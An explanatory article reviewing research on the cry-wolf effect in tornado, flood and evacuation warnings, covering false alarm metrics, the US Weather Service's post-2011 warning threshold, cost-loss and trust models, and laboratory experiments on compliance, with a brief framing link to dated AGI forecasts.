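# The cry-wolf effect: what research on hurricane, tornado and disaster warnings shows, and whether it applies to dated AGI forecasts

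## What counts as a false alarm, and how warnings are scored

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. It is named after the fable of the shepherd boy who raises false alarms about a wolf and gets no help when one comes. Researchers have looked for it mostly in warnings about natural hazards such as tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes. The same worry applies to public forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive by a given date, because the date can pass without it.

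The US National Weather Service checks its tornado warnings against what happened on the ground. It issues about 2,900 of them a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, from its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

A forecaster watching a storm on radar has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning. If she waits for stronger signs of rotation, she will issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. No threshold eliminates both errors as long as storms that produce tornadoes look much like storms that don't. The choice is harder if the cry-wolf hypothesis is right, because a false alarm then does more than send people to the basement for half an hour. It may also make them less likely to heed a later warning that turns out to be true.

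The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the hypothesis its standard modern form in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Later researchers cite him for two claims, which differ because people could trust a source less and still act on its warnings. In *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*, Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson describe the effect as a loss of the source's credibility. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues describe a belief among weather professionals that people grow complacent and stop taking protective action, such as sheltering.

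### The two-by-two table

Forecasters sort every case by whether they issued a warning and whether the event occurred. The numbers here are invented, for 10,000 cases.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 25 hits | 75 false alarms |
| No warning | 10 missed events | 9,890 quiet cases |

Three measures come out of the table, and they differ in what they divide by:

- False alarm ratio (FAR) = false alarms ÷ all warnings = 75 ÷ 100 = 75%
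- Probability of detection = hits ÷ all tornadoes = 25 ÷ 35 = 71%
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all cases without a tornado = 75 ÷ 9,965 = 0.75%

So the same forecaster is wrong in three out of four warnings but in fewer than one out of a hundred quiet cases. Writers often confuse these measures. Hannah Barnes and her co-authors call the ratio a "rate", and so does The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The Monitor article also defines detection as the percentage of warnings that prove right, which would make it 25% in the example instead of 71%.

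A high FAR is normal for rare events, even with a skilled forecaster. If *b* is the share of cases in which a tornado occurs, *d* the probability of detection and *f* the false alarm rate, then

FAR = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d b*].

In the example *b* is 0.35%. Suppose tornadoes were a hundred times as common, occurring in 3,500 of 10,000 cases, and the forecaster detected the same share of them and gave false alarms in the same share of cases without one. She would have 2,500 hits and about 49 false alarms, and her FAR would fall from 75% to about 2%, though her skill had not changed. If tornadoes stayed as rare as in the table, she would have to cut her false alarms from 75 to about eight, while keeping all 25 hits, to reach a FAR of 25%.

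The false alarm rate depends on what counts as a quiet case, which could include every cloudless afternoon or only the storms that made a forecaster hesitate. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, assume that one in ten of the cases a forecaster seriously considers is a tornado, a figure they admit is arbitrary. On that assumption, the example would have 315 quiet cases alongside its 35 tornadoes, and the false alarm rate would rise from 0.75% to 24%. The FAR would stay at 75% because it doesn't depend on the total number of quiet cases.

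The invented 75% is close to the real figure. Hannah Barnes and colleagues report that 75% of tornado warnings were false in 2008, and Trainor and colleagues give 74% for the five years before their study. The Christian Science Monitor put the figure at 73% in 2011 and 70% in 2015, and it has probably stayed near 70% since. In the latest official assessment, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), Bewley, Brinson and colleagues give the current goal as a FAR of no more than 71%. They find that the Weather Service met its FAR goal in nine of the twelve years they reviewed since fiscal year 2011.

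### Close calls

The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no confirmed tornado was on the ground inside the warned area before the warning expired. False alarms can therefore occur on days with no tornadoes or with many. On 18 February 2000, the Nashville office issued 40 tornado warnings in about four hours, but nobody reported a tornado, high winds or large hail in central or eastern Tennessee. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached, the Tallahassee office issued 70 false alarms on a day when 18 tornadoes touched down in its territory. Hannah Barnes and colleagues, who describe both cases, examined 13,593 false alarms from 2000 to 2004. They found that only 31.6% fell on days when the issuing office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its area, while the rest fell on days with at least one. Some "false" warnings may have been correct, because weak tornadoes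 in sparsely populated areas can go unconfirmed.

A different Barnes, with colleagues, argued in 2007 that the hit-or-false-alarm score is unfair to forecasters because it counts a warning that is off by two minutes the same as one that is off by two hours. They proposed grading each event by how far the warning erred in intensity, place and time, with five grades: unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned and falsely warned. This would separate a tornado that crosses open fields just outside the warned area from a storm that fizzled. The distinction also matters for the cry-wolf effect, because a family that hears the next town was hit has had a near miss, and it is far from obvious that near misses teach people to ignore warnings. Members of the public vary widely in what they call a false alarm.

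The Weather Service gives partial credit for detecting tornadoes, but its false alarm ratio (FAR) is still all or nothing. Since October 2007, it has divided each tornado's time on the ground into one-minute segments and credited itself with the share of segments it warned. This can make a late warning look better than it was. In December 2022, a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth region stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. People in the first part of its path had no notice, yet Bewley and colleagues show that the official method gave the warning an average lead time of 2.65 minutes.

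### The higher threshold after 2011

Around 2012 the Weather Service made a large change in practice that seems to rest on the cry-wolf hypothesis. Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to reconstruct the change from 31 years of warnings. In this theory, each storm presents the forecaster with some amount of evidence, and the forecaster warns when the evidence passes a threshold. Storms that go on to produce tornadoes tend to present more evidence than those that don't, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups measures skill. The threshold is a separate choice about whether to risk more missed tornadoes or more false alarms.

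To keep the record consistent, the detection rate counts only tornadoes for which the warning came before touchdown. It rose from 26% in 1986 to 70% in 2011. Part of the increase came from better forecasting skill, most likely because of the Doppler radars of the early 1990s. In the late 1990s, forecasters also lowered their threshold for issuing warnings, which increased detection a lot and false alarms a little. NOAA accepted that tradeoff. When the Weather Service was missing its FAR target for fiscal year 2005, NOAA cited surveys of emergency managers and the media in which a higher FAR was "tolerable" if it brought longer lead times and better accuracy.

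In the spring of 2011, tornadoes killed hundreds of people in Alabama and another devastated Joplin, Missouri. After an inquiry, the Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had desensitised many Joplin residents. Harold Brooks told The Christian Science Monitor that this finding was a key reason for the new attention to false alarms. The share of tornadoes warned in advance fell to 63% in 2012 and to 50% by 2016. When there was an advance warning, the average notice fell from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–2016.

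Brooks and Correia do not think that forecasting got worse or that storms became harder to forecast. Detection and false alarms fell together, as they would if forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing warnings. A loss of skill would have increased false alarms, or at least not reduced them. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes barely changed. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012. However, the default length of a tornado warning dropped from 45 to 30 minutes at the same time, and a shorter warning is less likely to still be in force when a tornado forms. Bewley and colleagues interviewed staff but could not establish the cause themselves, so they relied on the higher-threshold explanation from the literature. That explanation remains the best available, though no document shows that forecasters were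 told to raise the threshold by a set amount.

Brooks and Correia calculate that, near a FAR of 75%, lowering the FAR by one point should reduce detection by about two points. The official scores in The Christian Science Monitor show a larger drop. From 2011 to 2015, the FAR fell three points while detection fell seventeen, from 75% to 58%, and average lead time fell from 15 minutes to eight. These figures compare only two single years, and the shorter warnings account for some of the loss.

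Percentages also make the tradeoff look worse than counts do. Under the two-for-one rule, the forecaster in the invented table could lower her FAR from 75% to 72%, but her detection rate would fall from 71% to 65%. She would then have about 23 hits, 12 missed events and 59 false alarms, which is 16 fewer false alarms and two more missed tornadoes than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, including any weakening of people's response to future warnings. In 2018, Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated those harms.

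Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, point out that the official scores count every tornado equally, regardless of strength. Weaker tornadoes make up 97% of the total. The strongest 3% cause most of the deaths, and Bewley and colleagues find that the Weather Service has kept meeting its lead-time goal for these. However, Brooks and Correia found that lead time shrank by about the same amount for strong tornadoes as for weak ones.

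### Four outcomes that studies measure

The higher threshold is worthwhile only if people respond better to the warnings that remain. The Weather Service does not know whether they do. Bewley and colleagues found that it had no data on how the public responds to its tornado warnings. Outside researchers have studied this response, but they have measured four different things, and much of the apparent conflict in the literature comes from treating them as the same thing.

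Perceived accuracy is a person's own estimate of how often warnings come true, and it may have little to do with the FAR. Trainor and colleagues note that no official channel tells people afterwards that a warning was false, and that the Weather Service makes no special effort to publicise its yearly ratios. People form their estimates from the weather they see, television and their neighbours.

Credibility is how much people believe the source, and researchers usually measure it by asking about trust. Someone can think warnings are often wrong and still trust the forecasters. Hannah Barnes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a false alarm did not seem to hurt credibility if people understood the reason for it or saw it as useful practice.

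Compliance is doing what the warning advises, which is to shelter at once or, for people in mobile homes, to go somewhere sturdier. It doesn't always match belief. Someone who doubts the warning may still go down to the basement because it takes little effort, and people in mobile homes who believe it may have nowhere to go at two in the morning. It also matters whether a study records what people did in a real storm or what they say they would do in the next one.

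Casualties are the most important outcome, but also the hardest to learn from. NOAA told the evaluators that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and half of the deadly ones kill a single person, so a few storms can change any result. Deaths also depend on the tornado's strength, the time of day and the type of housing. A finding of more deaths where the FAR is high is important, but death records don't show whether people disbelieved the warning, believed it but stayed put, or never heard it.

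In all four, the effect of false alarms is also easily confused with the effect of frequent warnings. Where three in four warnings are false, places with many false alarms usually have many warnings overall. People there may tire of the number of warnings, including the true ones. This is warning fatigue, and the remedy is to issue fewer warnings, even if the remaining ones are no more accurate.

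## Why false alarms should weaken response in theory, and when they should not

A warning that proves false three times out of four can still be worth obeying every time if protective action prevents enough harm to justify the money, time and effort it takes. Meteorologists make this comparison with the cost-loss rule. A false alarm should change what people do only if it lowers their estimate of the chance that the next warning is true so far that protection no longer seems worthwhile.

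### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protective action costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. Someone who acts pays *C* for certain. Someone who does nothing loses *L* with probability *p*, so her average loss is *pL*. Acting is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. For someone who knows only the forecaster's record, *p* is one minus the FAR. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, cite work on this comparison from as early as 1922. Meteorologists still use it. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses it to measure what the model's forecasts are worth to users with different cost-loss ratios.

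With a FAR of 75%, *p* is 25%. If sheltering costs a hundredth of the loss, the ratio is 1%, so sheltering is well worth it. Over 100 warnings, a person who always shelters spends 100*C*, which equals one *L*, while a person who never shelters loses 25*L*. The FAR would have to pass 99% before ignoring the warnings became cheaper. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* likewise advises people with a lot to lose relative to the cost of protection to act even on a small chance of harm. The advice reverses when protection is expensive. Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (2018) describes a laboratory game built on the rule, in which some players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Their best choice was to take the risk whenever the probability of loss was below 75%, so a warning with a FAR of 75% would have given them no reason to pay for protection.

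For tornadoes, 25% is the chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area, and the chance that it hits a particular house is much smaller. Sheltering also takes time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. That is about $11.50 an hour, or $6 for half an hour in the basement. Suppose, for illustration, that when a tornado does occur, it hits one in a hundred of the warned houses and kills one in a hundred of the people in those houses who have not sheltered. If a life is worth $1.5 million and shelter prevents all of these deaths, then obeying a warning is worth about $37 per person on average. That is still about six times the cost of sheltering, rather than 25 times, but for people in mobile homes who have to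 drive somewhere safer, the cost may exceed the benefit.

Roulston and Smith also work through the fable. Responding costs six villagers $60, an hour's work each at $10, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his calls could be false. The villagers would not tolerate a FAR of about 67%, but at these prices they were wrong to stop coming, provided the boy was honestly reporting what he believed.

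A forecaster who states a probability has a further defence. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf, no wolf comes, and the villagers decide that his probabilities are wrong. But one day without a wolf is almost no evidence against his estimate. If 5% is correct, 14 warnings in a row will pass without a wolf about half the time.

### Learning from false alarms

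People rarely know the true FAR, so they estimate it from experience. A common way to model this is to write a person's starting belief as Beta(*a*, *b*), which treats her as if she had seen *a* true warnings and *b* false ones. Her estimated probability that the next warning will be true is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and each new false alarm adds one to *b*.

Suppose two people both start out thinking a warning has a 50% chance of being right. The first holds this belief firmly, Beta(5,5), and the second holds it weakly, Beta(1,1). After three false alarms, the first person's estimate falls to 5 ÷ 13, or 38%, and the second's falls to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

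| Starting belief | Estimate at first | After three false alarms | False alarms in a row before she stops complying, if the cost-loss ratio is 25% | The same, if the ratio is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5,5) | 50% | 38% | 11 | 491 |
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 20% | 3 | 99 |

With a cost-loss ratio of 25%, only the second person stops complying after three false alarms. The first trusts the warnings less but behaves as before, so a survey asking her about their accuracy would show a loss of credibility even though her behavior would show no cry-wolf effect. With a ratio of 1%, neither person would stop complying within any plausible run of false alarms.

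One true warning would also be enough to make the second person comply again, because it would raise her estimate from 20% to 33%. She is not necessarily making a mistake when she stops complying. If only one warning in five comes true and protection costs a quarter of the loss, ignoring the warnings costs less on average.

Someone who already knows that 75% of warnings are false alarms learns little from a few more, because at that rate three in a row will occur 42% of the time. False alarms should most affect people who have seen few warnings or who are almost indifferent between acting and not acting. Many people may be in the first group for dated AGI forecasts, since few of the dates have passed.

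Real people may not learn this way. Millner (2009), in *What is the true value of forecasts?*, assumed that they learn by reinforcement, repeating choices that have worked well, and derived that they get less value from forecasts than the cost-loss rule predicts. The shortfall is greatest for people with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill. This roughly fits the table, since a person with a very low ratio has good reason to protect herself whether she trusts the forecaster a lot or a little.

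### The best threshold when compliance varies

If false alarms reduce compliance, forecasters may want to warn less often. Several researchers have modelled that choice without fitting their models to data on how people respond to warnings. Their results show what would follow from a cry-wolf effect and are not evidence that one exists.

Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, *q*, to the cost-loss rule. When the forecaster thinks an event has probability *p* and issues no warning, the expected cost is *pL*. When she does warn, a share *q* of people pay *C* and the rest stay exposed, so the expected cost is

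*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*.

She warns whenever *p* is above a threshold. If *q* is fixed, the best threshold is still the cost-loss ratio, however low *q* is, so poor compliance alone is no reason to warn less often.

The answer changes when they assume that compliance rises with the threshold, on the grounds that a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. In the simplest version, compliance equals the threshold, so that 30% of people act if the forecaster warns at 30%. All forecast probabilities from 0 to 100% are equally common. If protection costs almost nothing, warnings at threshold *t* then prevent a share of all losses equal to

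*t*(1 − *t*²).

A threshold of 10% prevents only 10% of losses, because few people listen. A threshold of 90% prevents 17%, because the forecaster fails to warn of most events. The best threshold is 1 ÷ √3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. If everyone heeded the warnings, the best threshold would be close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and suggest that intolerance of false alarms might justify this.

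Their more general version weakens that justification. Compliance is now *t* raised to the power λ, where λ measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. At zero, everyone always complies. This version also allows high-probability forecasts to be rare, as they usually are for severe weather. Raising the threshold helps most when the cry-wolf effect is mild and high-probability forecasts are common. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and a λ of 0.2, moving the threshold from 1% to 30% raises compliance from about 40% to 79% and cuts the expected cost by more than half.

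For rare events, Roulston and Smith infer that the Met Office's 60% threshold would imply a λ that may be above 3. At a λ of 3, only 22% of people would act on a warning issued at that threshold. People would respond only to near-certain forecasts, which the forecaster could rarely make, so choosing the best threshold would save less than 5%. The savings are also small at any λ when protection costs half as much as the loss.

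Roulston and Smith derive the best threshold from an assumed compliance curve, and they call the real relationship "poorly understood". Their curve also departs from the cost-loss rule by making compliance depend only on the threshold, so in their model people who can shelter for free ignore low-probability warnings as readily as people who would lose a day's pay. Without a measured λ, the model can't show whether the US Weather Service was right to raise its threshold for tornado warnings after 2011.

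They recommend publishing probabilities. A forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" has to guess both the public's cost-loss ratios and its tolerance of false alarms. If she gives the probability, people can apply their own ratios.

### When the authority is more cautious than the public

Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, derive low compliance from a conflict of interest, rather than assuming a compliance curve. The conflict is between an authority that can order an evacuation and an evacuee who can obey or stay. The authority receives a signal of whether there is a threat, such as a smoke alarm, and the signal is correct with a known probability. The evacuee sees only the order. She works out how likely a threat is, given how readily the authority issues orders, and then applies the cost-loss rule.

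To illustrate the conflict, suppose a real threat is present one time in 2,000 and the signal is right 80% of the time. A person who stays during a real threat suffers $1.5 million of harm, and leaving removes 99% of that risk. Evacuating her costs the authority $120, including $20 to issue the order, and costs her $1,000.

- After a signal of danger, the chance of a threat is about 1 in 500. Leaving saves nearly $3,000 on average, so both sides want her to go.
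- After an all-clear, the chance is about 1 in 8,000 and leaving saves $186. The authority still wants her to go, because $186 is more than $120, but she would rather stay.

If she obeyed every order, the authority would issue orders after all-clears too, so an order would carry no information. She would be back to the original chance of 1 in 2,000, at which leaving saves $743, and she would stay. The only stable outcome with any evacuation orders is a mixed one, in which the authority issues them 68% of the time and she obeys 23% of them.

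In their own example, Rigos and colleagues set the evacuee's cost at $200 instead of $1,000 and report a cry-wolf effect at 80% accuracy. But at that cost, their formula gives a probability of about 39 that the authority orders an evacuation, which is impossible. A person who can save $743 on average by spending $200 would obey even if the order came every time. The effect does exist in their game, but only if leaving costs the evacuee more than it does in their example.

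More accurate detection removes the cry-wolf effect. At 90% accuracy, leaving after an all-clear saves only about $83, so the authority no longer has a reason to order an evacuation after one, and the evacuee can trust every order. Making orders more expensive to issue works the same way, though Rigos and colleagues consider it wasteful. They also recommend telling people when an evacuation is a drill. They expect no cry-wolf effect where leaving costs the evacuee less than it costs the authority, as in an airport or railway station.

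The model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and the accuracy of the signal, and that they calculate correctly. The game is also played only once, so nobody in it experiences a false alarm and then behaves differently. Compliance is low only because people expect unnecessary orders. The model can explain why people might discount an overcautious authority, but it can't predict how they would respond to a run of false alarms.

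### Trust that rises and falls with each warning

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, do model a run of false alarms. They simulate 1,000 years on a river with a levee. Each year the forecaster estimates the chance of a flood and warns if it is above a threshold. A flood that she has warned of does less damage if people are prepared, and preparedness is the average of two quantities that run from 0 to 1:

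- Memory of past floods jumps after a damaging flood and then fades, halving about every 25 years.
- Trust in the warnings rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed event. It does not change in years with neither a warning nor a flood.

In the model, a flood at full preparedness does a fifth of the damage it would do without a warning. If memory is held at 0.5, ten false alarms in a row reduce trust from 1 to 0, and the damage from the next correctly warned flood rises from 30% to 67% of the unwarned level. In one simulation, false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. A severe flood in year 452 then did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, even though the forecaster had warned of it.

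Sawada and colleagues derive from these assumptions that the forecaster should avoid low thresholds even if protective action is free, because each false alarm adds to the damage from later floods. They call this an "implicit cost". The earlier model they extended did not include trust, and it gave a reason to avoid false alarms only when the total cost of protection was comparable to that of the floods. Assuming such a high cost is hard to defend. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022), the peer-reviewed version of their work, cites an estimate that protection costs only about 2% of the damage it can avoid.

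The implicit cost is largest where high levees make floods rare. People forget past floods, and the forecaster has few chances to regain trust with a correct warning. Where floods are frequent, both memory and trust stay high, and adding trust to the model changes little. The best warning threshold also depends on how much trust each type of error loses. When a false alarm lowers trust by 0.8 and a missed event lowers it by only 0.1, the forecaster should set the threshold relatively high.

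The cry-wolf effect is an assumption in this model, since the equations make trust fall after each false alarm and preparedness fall with trust. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 version that their account of trust is "not fully supported by empirical data". They gave memory and trust equal weight because nobody had measured their relative importance. They also argue, citing Roulston and Smith, that the thresholds of real warning systems make sense only if the cry-wolf effect is taken into account. But Roulston and Smith offered only a possible justification for one threshold, and a forecaster's choice of threshold is at most evidence of what forecasters believe about the public.

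Because trust rises and falls by equal steps, at a FAR of 75% it would fall three times for every time it rose, and so be at or near zero most of the time. A person who learned by the Beta rule would settle on a 25% chance that a warning is correct and, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, would keep sheltering. The two approaches therefore imply different responses to the tornado warnings Americans already get.

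## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and compliance

Laboratory experimenters can control how many false alarms each person gets and then measure how that person responds to the next warning, which nobody can do with tornadoes. In most of these experiments, people respond less after false alarms, but the drop is usually small. It also depends heavily on whether people see only a warning or the probability behind it.

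### Matching the response to the alarm's record

Many of the older experiments used machine alarms instead of weather warnings. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) reviews several in which people reacted more slowly to alarms that were often false, or complied with them less. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and his colleagues found that most people matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of all the alarms. A minority answered every alarm or none.

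Psychologists call this habit probability matching, and it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. In the earlier example, with a FAR of 75% and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, always answering costs 1 per alarm and never answering costs 25 on average. Answering a random quarter of the alarms costs 0.25 + 0.75 × 25, or about 19 on average, so it loses most of the benefit of having an alarm.

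At these prices, people who follow the cost-loss rule would answer every alarm until the FAR passed 99%, whereas people who match would respond a little less with each rise in the FAR. If people responded to tornado warnings by matching, lowering the FAR from 75% to 72% would raise compliance from 25% to 28%, no matter how easy it was to shelter.

### The road-salting experiment

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested for a cry-wolf effect using weather forecasts. Their study grew out of an earlier experiment in which a computer aid advised students when to salt icy roads. The aid recommended salt on 42 of 60 nights, and 25 of those recommendations were false alarms. On average, students followed the advice for three nights and then abandoned it. This may have been a cry-wolf effect, but the experiment had no comparison group that received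 fewer false alarms.

In the new experiment, which LeClerc describes in most detail in his dissertation, each student ran a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Every night the student saw a forecast of the low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

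One of the nine groups saw only the temperature forecast. The other eight also got advice from the computer aid, which recommended salt whenever the probability of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Two groups were assigned to each threshold, and one of them also saw the probability. The missed freezes in the table are calculated from LeClerc's other figures.

| Threshold | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | FAR | Missed freezes | Final balance if obeyed |
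|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $0 |

The press release, PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), gives the same counts for the 10% and 20% thresholds. It reports a sample of 354 students, the number LeClerc analysed after dropping 34 of the 388 he recruited. He dropped some because their own temperature estimates were far from everyone else's and others because they had salted every night.

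LeClerc measured compliance relative to the students who got no advice. A score of 1.00 means that a group's choices matched the advice as often as those students' choices did. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. To take luck out of the results, he scored each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $5,000 times the probability of freezing for not salting.

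| Threshold | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, with probability | Trust, advice alone | Trust, with probability | Cost per night, advice alone | Cost per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

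The 20% threshold equals the cost-loss ratio and gives the best advice. Lowering it to 10% added nine false alarms and raised the FAR from 64% to 68%. Compliance fell from 1.16 to 1.05 with the advice-only and probability groups combined, and students made worse decisions, which is the cry-wolf effect that LeClerc and Joslyn report.

Reducing false alarms did not increase compliance. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but did not significantly change compliance, trust or decision quality among students who saw only the advice. Raising it to 40% removed 10 more, and compliance dropped to about 1.00, the level expected if the students had never seen the advice. At that threshold, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

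This experiment therefore supports both the claim that extra false alarms reduce compliance and the claim that removing false alarms does not restore it. The second finding is the relevant one for a weather service thinking of raising its warning threshold, as the US service did for tornadoes after 2011.

Adding a probability had a larger effect. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost by $59 a night. The rise in trust fell just short of statistical significance. Compliance rose only at the 20% and 30% thresholds and hardly changed at 10% or 40%, so the probability did not simply make students more willing to follow any advice they were given.

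The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is weaker than it first appears. At the 10% threshold the aid recommended salt on 56 of 60 nights, so students may have stopped paying attention because the advice almost never changed, which would be warning fatigue rather than lost trust. Following the 11 extra recommendations also cost $11,000 and prevented two penalties totaling $10,000, so a student who trusted the aid as much as ever could sensibly have refused them. Dropping the students who salted every night may have exaggerated the effect too, because at the 10% threshold those students were following the advice on 56 nights. In the release carried by PR Newswire, LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms only "a subtle contributing factor" to noncompliance.

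Trust and compliance followed different patterns. Average trust rose steadily with the threshold, from 2.33 at 10% to 2.76 at 40%, so students most trusted the aid that would have left them with nothing. Anyone who chose a threshold based on these trust ratings would have picked the worst one.

The advice also did not make the students good at the task. Salting every night has an expected cost of $1,000 a night. Students who saw only the advice averaged $1,052, and those who also saw the probability averaged $1,002. The typical student with advice alone would have done better by ignoring it and salting every night, as some of the students LeClerc excluded had done.

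### Advice, probabilities or both

Bolton and Katok compared advice with probabilities in the token game described earlier. In their first study, 240 students played 100 rounds each. Half could pay 25 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100, and the other half could pay 75. All the students knew that the probability of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some got no further information, some got advice on whether to pay, some got the probability for that round, and some got both.

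Someone who knows only the average does best by paying for protection when it costs 25 and taking the risk when it costs 75. Most students without a forecast did this. The table shows how often students made the best choice in each round, given that round's probability.

| Cost and best choice | No forecast | Advice | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, pay | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 75, take the risk | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
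| 25, take the risk | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| 25, pay | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

Probabilities worked much better than advice when people had to depart from their usual choice, while advice worked slightly better when it confirmed what they would have done anyway. The 75-token rounds in which paying was best most resemble a disaster warning, because most people's usual choice is to do nothing. In those rounds, 88% of students who saw the probability protected themselves, compared with 62% of those who got only advice.

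Bolton and Katok also found that past errors made students less likely to follow a forecast that went against their usual choice, but not one that agreed with it. Their estimates imply that each earlier error cut the odds of following a forecast that went against the usual choice by about 5% for students who saw probabilities and about 9% for those who saw only advice. For a given number of errors, though, students followed these forecasts more often as they gained practice over the rounds.

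They call this a cry-wolf effect, but the label is too narrow because they counted every forecast that turned out wrong in hindsight. That includes missed events, where students were told to take the risk and the loss then occurred. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which fits the averages they report, about nine in ten errors were missed events in the 75-token game, and about nine in ten were false alarms in the 25-token game. But in the 25-token game, the forecasts that students then followed less were the ones advising against protection. So the experiment is good evidence that people fall back on their usual choice when forecasts prove wrong, but it does not isolate the effect of false alarms on how people respond to later warnings.

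Explaining the advice is a possible remedy. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some of the 118 students exactly how the game calculated its recommendations. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of past errors but did not significantly improve students' choices, and it helped less than showing the probability.

Low probabilities can also discourage people from taking precautions. In his earlier salting experiments, where the cost-loss ratio was 17%, LeClerc found that students who saw a probability of roughly 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only the temperature forecast, even though salting was the right choice. They apparently saw one chance in five as a reason not to act. This is a problem for Roulston and Smith's proposal to publish probabilities, since the chance that a tornado will hit a particular house is far below 17% even during a warning.

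### False alarms and missed events compared

Recording only a yes-or-no choice can miss a partial loss of response, because people who do less than before may still count as complying. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem by asking people how much they would pay for protection. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online in July 2020 and presented them with ten imaginary seasons. In an extreme season, participants would lose their 500 points, worth £5, unless they had bought protection.

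Before each season, participants saw the forecast probability of extreme conditions, with a warning attached if it was 60% or higher. They then stated the most they would pay for protection, from 0 to 500 points. At the end, the computer picked one season and drew a random price. Anyone who had offered at least that much bought protection at the drawn price. Participants had no reason to misstate their offers, because an offer determined only whether they bought protection, not what they paid.

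For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts that often overstated the risk, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. The true risk was the same for everyone and averaged 50%. In the tenth season all three got accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared what each group offered.

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed event | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
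|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Risk often overstated | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Risk often understated | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

People who had been through many false alarms offered 25 fewer points after a warning, a drop of about 8%. This is the cleanest evidence of a cry-wolf effect in these experiments, because the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and used a large sample. The effect is small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. False alarms did not change what people offered when there was no warning.

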